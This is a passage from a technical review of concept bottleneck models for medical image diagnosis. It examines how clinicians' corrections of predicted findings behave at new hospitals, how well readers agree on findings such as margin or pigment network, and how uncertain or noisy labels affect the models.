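1. Each dataset that includes the finding supplies four texts about the state: a definition, synonyms, borderline cases, and a description of a lookalike that should not count.
2. A text encoder turns each text into a vector. If several datasets include the finding, the software averages their vectors, which reduces the influence of any one dataset's wording.
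3. For a new image, the concept encoder produces one vector per finding, and the software measures how similar it is to the stored vectors.
4. The score for state $v$ rises with similarity to the first three texts and falls with similarity to the lookalike:

$$s_v = \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{first three}} \alpha_x S_{v,x} \;-\; \beta\, \alpha_{\text{lookalike}}\, S_{v,\text{lookalike}}.$$

$S$ is the similarity, and UniCon learns the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in training.

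Averaging works well if two hospitals describe the same thing in different words, but if they use the same word for different things, as the radiologists in Cambridge did with "consolidation", the average may match neither meaning.

The other part of UniCon is a reliability gate, a small network that gives each finding a value between 0 and 1 for each image. UniCon multiplies the finding's scores by that value before they reach the diagnosis head. The gate's training target is 1 if the image comes from a dataset that includes the finding and 0 otherwise, so it learns mostly to distinguish types of image, not whether a prediction is correct. For example, it greatly reduces the scores for streaks in a clinical photograph, but it could still give streaks a value near 1 in a blurred dermoscopic image where the encoder can't detect them.

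The gate also makes the effect of an edit harder to predict. According to the published formula, when a dermatologist corrects a finding, the software sets the chosen state to 1 and the finding's other states to 0, and the head then receives the scores of all the other findings without the gate. Suppose a plaque has a score of 0.8 and a gate value of 0.1, so the head normally receives 0.08. If a dermatologist corrected the pigment network, the head would receive 0.8 for the plaque, although it learned from gated scores.

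The actual software may work differently, since the first wrong edit in the published results changed neither the accuracy nor the error score. But if the gate also applies to edited findings, it would nearly cancel some edits. For example, if a dermatologist recognised a dermoscopic structure in a clinical photograph and edited that finding, the edit would have little effect, although the paper presents this kind of edit as a strength.

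### UniCon's results on outside images

The researchers trained UniCon on Derm7pt (dermoscopic images) and SkinCon (clinical photographs), and kept a third collection, PH2, for testing only. Without edits to the findings, UniCon's AUROC for the diagnosis was 0.903 on Derm7pt, 0.950 on SkinCon and 0.786 on PH2. On PH2, an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 0.728 and the best competing method reached 0.781. A lead of 0.005 on only 120 test images is weak evidence that UniCon is better.

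The paper's appendix also reports simulated corrections, in a table labelled PH2. For each correction, the program entered either the stored label or a deliberately wrong value.

| Findings edited per image | Accuracy with correct edits | Accuracy with wrong edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 1 | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| 9 | 78.6% | 70.6% |
| 15 | 81.1% | 71.4% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.3% |

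These results would be direct evidence that corrections help on images from another source, but they don't fit the paper's own description of PH2.

The number of findings is wrong. The paper lists five concepts for PH2, but the program edited 18, the same number of clinical findings that the researchers kept from SkinCon after removing those with too few labels.

**The number of images is also wrong.** If there were 120 test images, accuracies could differ only in steps of 0.83 percentage points, but some differ by 0.4. No whole number of images out of 120 gives 73.9%. Every accuracy in the table fits 238 images, with 176 correct diagnoses before any edits, 180 after one correct edit and 197 after 18. The error scores also fit 238 images if the model chose among three diagnoses. None of the test sets the paper lists has 238 images.

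The paper reports the largest gain as 7.1 percentage points in the main text, from 15 correct edits, and as 8.8 points in the appendix, from all 18.

The starting accuracy of 73.9% supports the PH2 label because it matches the F1 score of 0.739 that the paper reports for diagnosis on PH2. But accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the match may be a coincidence.

The mismatch could come from a mislabeled table or a different version of the dataset, and it doesn't show that the edits failed. But until the researchers explain it, the table isn't evidence that corrections carry over to another source. If the images came from SkinCon, for instance, the experiment would be another test of corrections on the same collection used for training. The only clear result for outside images is for diagnosis without edits.

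Whichever images the program used, the wrong edits also cast doubt on the UniCon paper's claim that the response to edits proves the findings drive the diagnosis. When the program entered wrong values for all 18 findings, UniCon still got 172 of the 238 diagnoses right, only four fewer than before. The worst result, with nine or 11 wrong edits, was eight fewer. If the findings drove the diagnosis, 18 wrong values should cause far more errors. The head may depend mainly on inputs that the program didn't change, such as the codebook's other findings.

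A dermatologist's mistakes would do little harm, which is reassuring, but a model that hardly reacts to wrong findings may also react too weakly to correct ones. After 18 correct edits, 41 diagnoses were still wrong.

### Adjusting a finished model with a few local images

The blood cell models built by He et al. lost accuracy with new stains, so they proposed a quick adjustment for a new site. The hospital supplies four or eight images for each diagnosis. These images need confirmed diagnoses but not labeled findings. The software then changes how strongly some findings count, without retraining the model.

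1. Using images from the training source, it records the mean $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each finding's predicted values, separately for each diagnosis.
2. It runs the model on the hospital's images and collects the new values $\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_N$ for the same finding and diagnosis.
3. It flags the finding if the new values, together with the old mean, are unusually spread out:

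$$\text{SD}(\bar{c}, \hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_N) \geq \tau\sigma.$$

4. If it flags a finding for more than half of the diagnoses, it multiplies that finding by 0 in all future images. If it flags a finding for fewer diagnoses, and the finding was usually present in one of them at the training source, it multiplies the finding by 2.

The researchers set $\tau$ to 1.4 for skin images and 1.1 for blood cells. Suppose the finding is "no granules", which helps identify monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Among monocytes at the training source, its mean was 0.9 and its standard deviation was 0.1, so the threshold is 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. Four monocytes at the new hospital get values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Together with 0.9, these have a standard deviation of 0.24, which exceeds the threshold. If the software flags the finding only for monocytes, it doubles the finding's value for every cell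 from then on, so 0.5 becomes 1.0. The change applies to every cell because the cell types aren't known in advance.

The rule can miss a shift that moves all the values by the same amount. If the four new values were identical, the software would flag a skin finding only once they differed from the old mean by 3.5 standard deviations. With eight identical values, this threshold would rise to about 4.5 standard deviations, so more images can make the rule less sensitive to this kind of shift.

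The table shows accuracy on real image collections from other sources. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy of models that the researchers retrained on new images with diagnosis labels, using eight images per diagnosis for skin and four for blood cells.

| Outside collection | Encoder | No adjustment | Adjusted, 4 images per diagnosis | Adjusted, 8 images per diagnosis | Retrained |
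|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | VGG16 | 65.7% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 69.7% |
| Skin | ResNet34 | 62.9% | 64.2% | 70.1% | 64.9% |
| First blood cell collection | VGG16 | 84.1% | 84.3% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| First blood cell collection | ResNet34 | 80.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 90.6% |
| Second blood cell collection | VGG16 | 75.1% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| Second blood cell collection | ResNet34 | 37.4% | 55.0% | 50.9% | 75.7% |

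The adjustment helps in every row, but retraining works better for blood cells, often by a wide margin. He and colleagues object that retraining ruins the model for its original images. For example, their ResNet34 model fell from 99.8% to 63.0% on those images after they retrained it for the second blood cell collection. This is a serious problem if one model serves several hospitals, but it matters much less to a hospital that uses the model only on its own images. One of the paper's reviewers recommended rejection partly because retraining gave more usable results on the new images.

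### Conflicting statements about corrections

The paper's experiments cover only diagnoses, so they don't support the statement by He and colleagues that corrections don't consistently help on unfamiliar medical images.

Their published reply to the reviewers gives evidence to the contrary. A reviewer had asked whether corrections still worked, since joint training can cause leakage. He and his colleagues replied that they had tested corrections on the skin images, where both the familiar and the outside collection have labelled findings. With every method except retraining, the diagnoses improved on both collections as the number of corrections rose. The retrained models improved very little or got worse.

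This result is encouraging because the outside skin images come from another source and the model passes only one value per finding to the head. But the reply contains no figures, so the gain could be large or trivial. It's also unclear how the researchers reconcile the result with the statement they left in their paper.

The result for retrained models is plausible. The model was retrained with the right diagnoses but no labels for the findings, so the predicted values could drift from their clinical meaning. A hospital that retrains a model on its own diagnoses should therefore test corrections again, even if accuracy has improved.

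The quick adjustment also needs a special rule for corrections. If the software multiplied a finding by 0 after a dermatologist had corrected it, the correction would have no effect. He et al. say that their software skips the adjustment for corrected findings.

### Learning from unlabelled images

*Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents CUDA, a method that trains on labelled images from the original source and completely unlabelled images from the new one. Like a concept embedding model, CUDA stores each finding as a vector.

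During training, an extra network called a discriminator learns to identify an image's source from its vectors. The encoder learns to produce vectors that make this difficult, while still predicting the findings and the diagnosis on the labelled images. The training goal for the encoder and the head is

$$L = L_Y + \lambda_c L_C - \lambda_d \min(L_D, \tau),$$

where $L_D$ is the discriminator's log loss. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the discriminator fail. With equal numbers of images from the two sources, a discriminator that can only guess has a log loss of 0.69.

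If $\tau$ is lower than that, the reward stops before the two sources look identical. This allows for real differences, because a finding may be more common at one source. In the bird photographs, 19% of one set and 17% of the other were mainly brown. An encoder forced to match the two sets exactly would get some of those birds wrong.

In principle, CUDA could reduce leakage poisoning, because its training discourages scanner-specific detail that would help the discriminator tell the two sources apart. However, the training matches vectors that contain predicted findings. Correcting a finding changes the vector, and the training objective does not require corrected vectors from the two sources to match.

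Xu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error at the new source:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \leq \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \eta + R\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the diagnosis error at the old source when the findings are correct, and $d$ measures how much the vectors from the two sources differ. The last term is a constant $R$ times the error in the predicted findings at the old source. CUDA tries to reduce these three terms. The remaining term, $\eta$, is the combined error of the best single diagnosis head for both sources. If shadowing implies a high cancer risk at one hospital and a low risk at another, no single head is accurate at both, and matching the vectors doesn't fix this.

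One of the proofs also assumes that each diagnosis is equally common at both sources, which may not be true of two hospitals.

The medical experiment tested transfer between groups of patients with different skin tones, not between hospitals. The models trained on images of one group and diagnosed skin conditions in another, using SkinCon's 48 findings. Over three pairs of groups, CUDA's average accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary bottleneck model and 77.1% for the best method without named findings.

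The ordinary bottleneck model may have been a weak baseline. For each of the three pairs, its accuracy was identical in every training run, which could happen if it always predicted the most common diagnosis.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues tested corrections only on bird photographs with changed backgrounds. A program supplied the true values for a growing share of the concepts, and CUDA was more accurate than the other concept models at every step. This suggests that matching the sources needn't prevent corrections from working. It is still unknown whether the same is true for skin images, or for two hospitals with different scanners.

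### Edits that retrain the model

*Beyond Explanation*, the October 2026 study that used Mayo Clinic ultrasound scans and public chest X-rays, uses the word "intervention" for two different procedures, one of which is editing a single patient's findings. It gives a few case studies in which these edits fixed a wrong diagnosis, but doesn't report how often edits help or harm.

The other procedure produces the paper's "post-intervention" scores. It uses edits as training material for the diagnosis head.

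1. The software receives a misdiagnosed case along with the true diagnosis.
2. It ranks the findings by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score for that diagnosis.
3. It tries the top finding as present and as absent, then every combination of the top two, and continues until the model gives the true diagnosis or the search reaches its limit.
4. It retrains the head on the edited lists of findings, paired with the true diagnoses.

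The software never checks whether the new findings are true. In the first breast ultrasound example, the model gave a lump a 31% probability of cancer. Suppose the lump is a cancer without a spiculated margin. The software would try changing the margin first because it has the largest weight. Setting it to "present" raises the probability to 77% and corrects the diagnosis, but makes the finding false. The retrained head would then learn from this false finding. These edits can reveal what the model relies on, but they aren't the kind of corrections a clinician would make.

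The gains from retraining were small. Accuracy on the 644 unfamiliar ovarian scans rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, or about eight more correct diagnoses, and AUROC stayed at 0.839. On 164 familiar test scans, accuracy stayed at 85.0%, four points below the Mayo Clinic's original system. On the chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 57% to 59%.

The software made its edits on held-out cases, but the paper describes only the ultrasound training scans and the two test sets. Some test scans may therefore also have supplied examples for retraining, which would inflate the scores.

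Expert clinicians helped choose the 34 ultrasound findings and reviewed predictions and edits on unfamiliar scans, but the paper gives no scores for this review and doesn't name a second hospital as the source of the scans. The study therefore didn't measure whether the clinicians' corrections work at another hospital.

### Removing misleading findings for every patient

*CLEAR* (2026), a paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, describes another change to the model as an intervention. CLEAR compares a chest X-ray with 368,294 observations that a language model extracted from radiology reports, and a linear classifier uses the similarities to predict a diagnosis.

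To detect enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the area between the lungs that contains the heart, the classifier relied most on observations about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. It did so because the two labels often occurred together in the Boston training data. When the researchers retrained the classifier on only the 49,167 observations about the area between the lungs, AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784.

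Unlike a correction, this method repairs the classifier itself, so it applies to all future patients. But someone has to recognise the misleading relationship and retrain the classifier, and the method doesn't show what happens when a radiologist overwrites a finding on one X-ray. The repaired classifier also scored lower than CheXzero, an older model without named findings, which reached 0.896 without a classifier trained on top of it.

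The improvement was measured on X-rays from 500 Stanford patients. The classifier was trained only on Boston X-rays, but the encoder had been trained on images of other Stanford patients, so Stanford was not a completely new hospital. The *CLEAR* supplement reports results from collections in Vietnam, Spain and Indiana that were not used in training, but these cover only diagnoses and calibration. In the concept bottleneck version, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points. These gaps look excellent, although small gaps are easier to achieve when most diagnoses are rare.

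The researchers asked three radiologists to judge 130 observation-disease pairs without knowing how CLEAR had ranked them. The radiologists considered 89.8% of the top-ranked observations relevant to the disease. But a relevant observation can still be impossible to correct from the image. For example, the bottleneck version includes "Severe pulmonary edema worsened", which a radiologist can't verify without an earlier X-ray.

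### Earlier attempts to build in medical knowledge

Two papers from 2024 describe attempts to prepare models for new sources during training, and both report better diagnoses. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) made the head give more weight to findings that clinicians consider important. A pathologist looked at 50 images of white blood cells and rated each finding's importance for each cell type as high, medium or low. For skin lesions, the researchers took the findings' importance from a published discussion.

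The training measures how much the probability of diagnosis $k$ changes when the software sets finding $l$ to zero:

$$\Delta_{k,l} = \big|\hat{y}_k - \hat{y}_k^{(l \to 0)}\big|.$$

A penalty pushes this change towards 1 for important findings and towards 0 for unimportant ones. For example, granule colour is important for identifying eosinophils, but cell shape is not.

Pang and colleagues did not test corrections, but the penalty should affect how much each correction changes the diagnosis. Correcting the granule colour would change it more, and correcting the cell shape would change it less. This is useful if the pathologist's priorities suit the new hospital. But if a different stain changes the colour of the granules, the training would make the model rely more on a misleading finding.

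In one comparison, the F1 score rose from 66.3% to 70.5% on the first outside blood cell collection and from 54.5% to 58.4% on the second. With randomly chosen priorities, the scores were 67.4% and 52.7%, which suggests that the pathologist's ratings helped, although the margins of error overlap. A later attempt by He and colleagues was less successful. They added the same kind of training to two models and tested each on three outside collections, and the F1 score fell in four of the six comparisons. In the worst case, accuracy dropped from 37.4% to 16.7%, below the 20% expected from choosing among five cell types at random.

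KnoBo, the system in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024), takes its findings from textbooks and other medical texts and phrases them as questions, such as whether a skin lesion looks waxy. Two medical students rated the findings as highly relevant to the diagnosis and easy to verify in an image. KnoBo also uses medical knowledge to limit how closely the model's parameters follow the training data. This improved performance when the source of the images changed but reduced it on familiar sources.

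A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it would still need to test edits separately, because constraining the model can make edits less effective, as it did for knees in the robot study.

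## Whether clinicians agree on the findings they are asked to correct

Most tests of corrections use a program that copies stored labels, so they don't account for clinicians misjudging a finding. When two radiologists disagree about whether a margin is spiculated, one of them would enter a wrong correction. Several studies have measured how often clinicians disagree about real images, but the clinicians in those studies weren't correcting a concept model.

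### How kappa measures agreement

Suppose two radiologists look at the same 100 lumps and record whether each margin is spiculated.

| | Second radiologist: spiculated | Second radiologist: not spiculated |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: spiculated | 15 | 10 |
| First radiologist: not spiculated | 10 | 65 |

They agree on 80 lumps, but some of that is luck. Each of them calls 25% of the lumps spiculated. If they picked those lumps at random, they would both say "spiculated" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of lumps and both say "not spiculated" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance agreement $p_e$:

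$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.47.$$

Researchers often describe kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and values above 0.80 as almost perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two readers.

Kappa depends on how common the finding is, so two findings can have very different kappas even if readers agree on them equally often. In *Value of CT features for predicting EGFR mutations and ALK positivity*, two readers described 827 lung cancers. They agreed on spiculation in 782 cases and on the margin in 777, but kappa was 0.61 for spiculation and 0.85 for the margin. These figures imply that chance would produce 86% agreement on spiculation and 59% on the margin.

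Kappa is almost useless when nearly every answer is the same. In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues asked 20 international experts to annotate 248 dermoscopic images, with five experts per image. Other specialists had submitted the images as clear examples of 31 features. The table shows how well the experts agreed on some of these features.

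| Feature | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peppering (fine grey specks) | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| Typical pigment network | 86% | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Atypical pigment network | 70% | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Structureless brown area | 43% | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Broadened pigment network | 38% | −0.29 | −0.19 |

Almost every expert saw the peppering, so kappa's formula puts chance agreement at about 92%, and kappa is close to zero. Gwet's coefficient puts chance agreement at about 8% for the same answers. A hospital that measures agreement among its own readers should therefore report raw agreement alongside any adjusted measure. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared raw agreement with three adjusted measures on the same decisions about 401,682 women from 22 English screening centres.

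### The findings on which readers agree least

Published kappas for breast ultrasound vary widely. The table compares *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, from 2013, with *Diagnostic Utility of Automated Breast Volume Scan*, a 2025 study in which a machine moved the probe.

| Descriptor | Kappa, 2013 | Kappa, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0.66 | 0.84 |
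| Posterior features | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Shape | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Echo pattern | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Margin | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The automated scans may be easier to read, but the cases were probably easier too. More than half of the 108 lumps were rated BI-RADS category 5 on the automated scans, meaning almost certainly cancer, and such lumps tend to have obvious features. Only two radiologists took part in this study. Bunnell and colleagues' two radiologists also agreed much better on margin than on posterior features, though they had only two options for margin.

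The low figure for margin in 2013 is worrying because margin was the most informative descriptor in BUS-BRA. Correcting the margin could improve a diagnosis more than correcting any other descriptor, but radiologists may often get that correction wrong.

In dermoscopy, readers agree least on vague areas of colour and on subtypes of a pattern. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists described 200 lesions, about half of them melanomas. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.55 for shiny white streaks, 0.42 for an atypical pigment network, 0.18 for blue-black pigmentation and 0.05 for structureless brown areas.

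The experts in the study by Liopyris and colleagues also marked where they saw each feature. In 92 pairs of overlapping markings, one expert called the network typical and another called it atypical. The two marked areas overlapped by 53% on average. A dermatologist using NeRD, the skin lesion system that writes its findings as text, would have to make the same distinction.

Dermatologists can agree on a diagnosis while disagreeing on the findings. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists examined 204 images for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and for seven findings. They agreed closely on the diagnosis (Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 in the results section, although the abstract gives 0.99). But on average, two dermatologists gave the same full list of findings for only 128 images. Agreement was low for the spoke-wheel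 pattern, partly because it was rare. The researchers suggest that dermatologists who have already seen a clear sign of the cancer may overlook subtler ones. With a concept model, these dermatologists would be correcting the findings, on which they agree less than on the diagnosis.

Agreement on lung nodules also depends on the finding and the study. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, pairs of readers agreed on pleural retraction (a pulling-in of the lung's lining) 89% of the time, on the margin 64% and on the texture of the nodule's hazy part 53%. Agreement was much better in *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, a 2026 multicentre study of small solid nodules, where the lowest kappa for a categorical finding was 0.77, for lobulation. Its three radiologists still disagreed in 179 cases about whether the density was uniform,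 and they changed their own answers in 60, 45 and 32 cases when they reread the scans.

### Readers at different hospitals

When a model is used at another hospital, different clinicians read the images. In *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals*, Kim, You and colleagues (2026) compared Lung-RADS categories for 60 patients whom 29 Korean hospitals had referred to a larger one after lung cancer screening. Radiologists assign these categories from findings such as a nodule's size and type.

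Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.30 between the referring hospitals and the larger hospital, but 0.82 between the larger hospital's routine readings and a separate reading by one of its specialists. That specialist had also done some of the routine readings at least six months earlier, so the 0.82 partly measures the specialist's consistency with their own earlier readings.

The hospitals' categories implied different follow-up for 30 patients, and for 21 of them the recommended follow-up times differed by at least nine months. The radiologists were looking at the same nodule or lesion in every case, but they differed on its size in 11 cases, on its other characteristics in nine, and on what it was in ten, for example whether it was a nodule or an infection. Two lesions that referring hospitals had called infections were cancers.

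The referring hospitals sent patients with suspicious scans, so disagreement may be less common in ordinary screening. The larger hospital's radiologists also had clinical information, and Kim and colleagues did not know how experienced the referring radiologists were. The study still suggests that good agreement within one department is weak evidence of agreement with another.

### When the reader is wrong more often than the model

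None of these studies can say how often a reader is wrong, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer but not whether a margin looked indistinct. A rough conversion is possible for a yes-or-no finding that half of the patients have. If two readers each err at a rate $r$, equally often in both directions and independently of each other, then

$$\kappa = (1 - 2r)^2.$$

An error rate of 7% gives a kappa of 0.74, and a rate of 20% gives 0.36, which is close to the 2013 figure for margin. That comparison is only approximate because the 2013 study allowed more than two margin types.

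Suppose a reader who is wrong about a finding in 20% of cases uses a model that is wrong about it in 15%. At a new hospital, the model is wrong in 35%. The reader judges the finding before looking at the model's answer, and the reader's errors are independent of the model's.

| | Model wrong in 15% | Model wrong in 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model is wrong | 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% | 0.35 × 0.80 = 28% |
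| Only the reader is wrong | 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% | 0.65 × 0.20 = 13% |
| Both are wrong | 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% | 0.35 × 0.20 = 7% |
| Reader is right when they disagree | 12 / 29 = 41% | 28 / 41 = 68% |
| Findings wrong if the reader's value always counts | 20% | 20% |

At the first hospital, the reader is wrong in most disagreements with the model, so always accepting the reader's value raises the error rate from 15% to 20%. At the second hospital, always accepting the same reader's value lowers the error rate from 35% to 20%. Corrections by an imperfect reader can therefore be more useful where the model is less accurate.

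Readers and models often make the same mistakes, since a blurred image can mislead both. An encoder trained on one radiologist's labels may also copy that radiologist's habits. If $m$ is the model's error rate and $s$ is the share of cases in which both are wrong, then the reader is right in this share of the disagreements:

$$\frac{m - s}{m + r - 2s}.$$

Suppose both are wrong in 10% of cases at the first hospital instead of 3%. The reader is then right in 5 of every 15 disagreements, or 33%. If both are wrong in 15% of cases at the second hospital, the reader is right in 20 of every 25 disagreements, or 80%. When more errors are shared, whoever is more accurate overall is right in a larger proportion of the disagreements.

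Accepting every value from the reader still leaves a 20% error rate, but errors that the reader and the model share are harder to notice. If both were wrong on the same 10% of values at the first hospital, the reader would agree with two-thirds of the model's mistakes.

### What models do with an uncertain correction

A reader who is unsure could enter a probability instead of "present" or "absent". Collins, Raman and colleagues first examined how concept models handle such probabilities in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023). They used sums of handwritten digits, chest X-rays from Stanford and the bird photographs. The study did not include clinicians or data from a second hospital.

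In the digit and X-ray experiments, a program entered corrections as values between zero and one, rather than as exactly zero or one. Models trained only on definite labels benefited much less from these corrections, even when the uncertainty was low. Training with some uncertain labels helped, including when their uncertainty differed from that of the corrections, but too much uncertainty in the training labels was harmful.

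The original bird annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", which a model can't use until somebody turns the words into numbers. The number chosen for "probably" sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. These labels also don't specify which options the doubt applies to. For instance, a radiologist who hesitates between an indistinct and an angular margin may be certain that the margin isn't circumscribed, and spreading the doubt over every option would discard that certainty.

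To record people's actual uncertainty, the researchers asked 89 online participants to give probabilities for 28 groups of features in two photographs each, which produced 4,984 answers. Most participants' probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well, but a few people's were far off. On average, the small probabilities they gave were too low and the large ones too high. Some of their answers corrected the predicted species, but others made a correct prediction wrong. Training on uncertain labels only partly solved this. The participants weren't bird experts, and about half the photographs were ones the models had repeatedly got wrong, so clinicians might do better.

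### Mistakes in the training labels

Disagreement also affects the model before anyone corrects it, because the head learns from labels that readers supplied. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) simulated this by randomly reversing a share of the concept labels for the bird photographs. Reversing the concept labels alone did nearly as much damage as also reversing the same share of species labels. A program then corrected the concepts.

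| Labels reversed in training | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | About 58% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | About 23% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 10% or 20% of the training labels reversed, corrections still recover almost all the lost accuracy. At 40%, even a perfectly corrected model is less accurate than an uncorrected one trained on clean labels. The corrected findings are all true, but the head, which predicts the diagnosis from them, has learned the wrong weights. On animal photographs, uncorrected accuracy fell less, from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% of the labels reversed and to 41.9% with 40%.

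Although the label errors were spread evenly across the bird concepts, about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of the labels reversed, the encoder was right about these concepts only 40% of the time, compared with 99% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the classification were all among those that lost more accuracy than average.

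Park and colleagues also entered deliberately wrong corrections. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy when a few corrections were wrong, while models trained on noisy labels lost much more.

Random reversals only roughly approximate disagreement among clinicians, because each clinician has consistent habits that a model can learn. In the skin cancer study, Silva-Clavería and colleagues trained the same AI tool twice, once on one dermatologist's labels and once on the consensus of four. The two versions reported identical findings for only 55.5% of the test images.

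Changes in training can reduce the damage from random mistakes, but neither of the two methods described here can be used to determine which of two radiologists is right. Park and colleagues used a training method that favours solutions whose error changes little when the model's weights change slightly. It raised accuracy on the birds from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of the labels reversed, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% reversed. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) instead replaces the usual concept loss with one adapted from preference learning. In tests with 10% to 40% of the labels reversed, this generally made the predictions and the response to corrections more robust.

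### Letting readers express doubt

If the interface accepts probabilities, a reader who is unsure about a finding can make a smaller change. In the first breast ultrasound example, the encoder gave "spiculated margin" a probability of 0.2. Entering 1 raised the probability of cancer from 0.31 to 0.77, while entering 0.8 would raise it to 0.67.

The software could also combine the reader's answer with the encoder's prediction instead of overwriting it. A reader who is wrong 20% of the time is four times as likely to answer "present" when the margin is spiculated as when it isn't. That answer would raise the encoder's probability of spiculation from 0.2 to 0.5 (odds of 0.25 to 1), and the probability of cancer would rise to only 0.49. This calculation assumes that the reader and encoder make independent errors, that the reader's error rate is known, and that the encoder's probabilities are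 reliable, which may not be true at a new hospital.

Collins and colleagues note that annotators also take substantially longer when they have to state their uncertainty as probabilities. Letting readers skip a finding takes less time, and Lai and colleagues did this by offering the option "not assessable".

### Written definitions and shorter lists

Definitions help most when readers see the same thing but name it differently. They aren't enough on their own, since BI-RADS already defines its terms and readers in the 2013 study still had a kappa of only 0.33 for margin.

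Merging similar terms can raise agreement more. When Liopyris and colleagues combined the four types of pigment network into one feature, agreement rose to 100%, but merging regular and irregular dots raised it only from 60% to 61%. Merging also removes detail, so a dermatologist can no longer tell the model that a network is atypical, which may be the important part.

Shorter lists may also be easier to check. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested 125 online participants on photographs of everyday scenes. They recognised 72% of the concepts in each image when the list had eight entries and 57% when it had 32. Clinicians know the terms on their lists better than these participants did, but have less time to check them.

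### Second readers and adjudication

Adding readers reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The next table compares several procedures for a yes-or-no finding, assuming that every reader is wrong 20% of the time and that all errors are independent. The two hospitals are the same as before, with the model wrong in 15% of cases at one and 35% at the other.

| Procedure | Human readings per finding | Findings wrong, first hospital | Findings wrong, second hospital |
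|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's value | 0 | 15% | 35% |
| One reader overwrites the model | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| A second reader decides when the first disagrees with the model | 1.29 or 1.41 | 8.8% | 15.2% |
| Two readers, and a third decides when they disagree | 2.32 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

At the first hospital, correcting the model's findings does harm with a single reader but becomes useful when a second reader checks the findings on which the first disagrees with the model. This requires 29% more readings. The benefit shrinks if the readers make the same mistakes, if the second reader defers to the first, or if the model's answer influences the first reader's.

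The simplest way to combine several readers' training labels is a majority vote. Silva-Clavería and colleagues compared this with expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each image shows a finding and using those probabilities to update its estimates of each reader's error rates. The two methods gave the same findings for 200 of the 204 images, so a majority vote would have been nearly as good here. Both methods required four dermatologists to each label 1,434 images, a total of 5,736 readings.

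Lai and colleagues needed fewer readings per image for their breast ultrasound labels because their senior reader settled only the disagreements between the first two readers. They don't report in their appendix on the procedure how often those two agreed, so it is hard to judge how much the simulated corrections differ from what a single radiologist would have entered.

A hospital could run the same procedure on a sample of its own scans, then compare the model's predictions and another reader's answers against the settled labels. That reader shouldn't have helped settle the labels, since this would make their error rate look too low. If the model is more accurate than the reader on some findings, the hospital could require a second opinion before anyone overwrites the model's predictions for those findings.

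## How people use the chance to edit

Unlike the programs in simulated tests, people may leave a wrong finding alone, or change a correct one just to see what the model does. Ma and Gilhuijs only simulated corrections and left tests with radiologists to future work. Two other groups have let people edit findings, but most of their participants weren't clinicians, and neither group compared hospitals.

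### Who edited, and how often

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant diagnosed ten photographs from SkinCon as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model suggested a diagnosis and displayed its findings, such as "plaque" or "scale", with a slider for each. Moving a slider updated the diagnosis immediately. Half the participants also saw heat maps.

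The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total in the player's hand. Only half of the players could edit these concepts.

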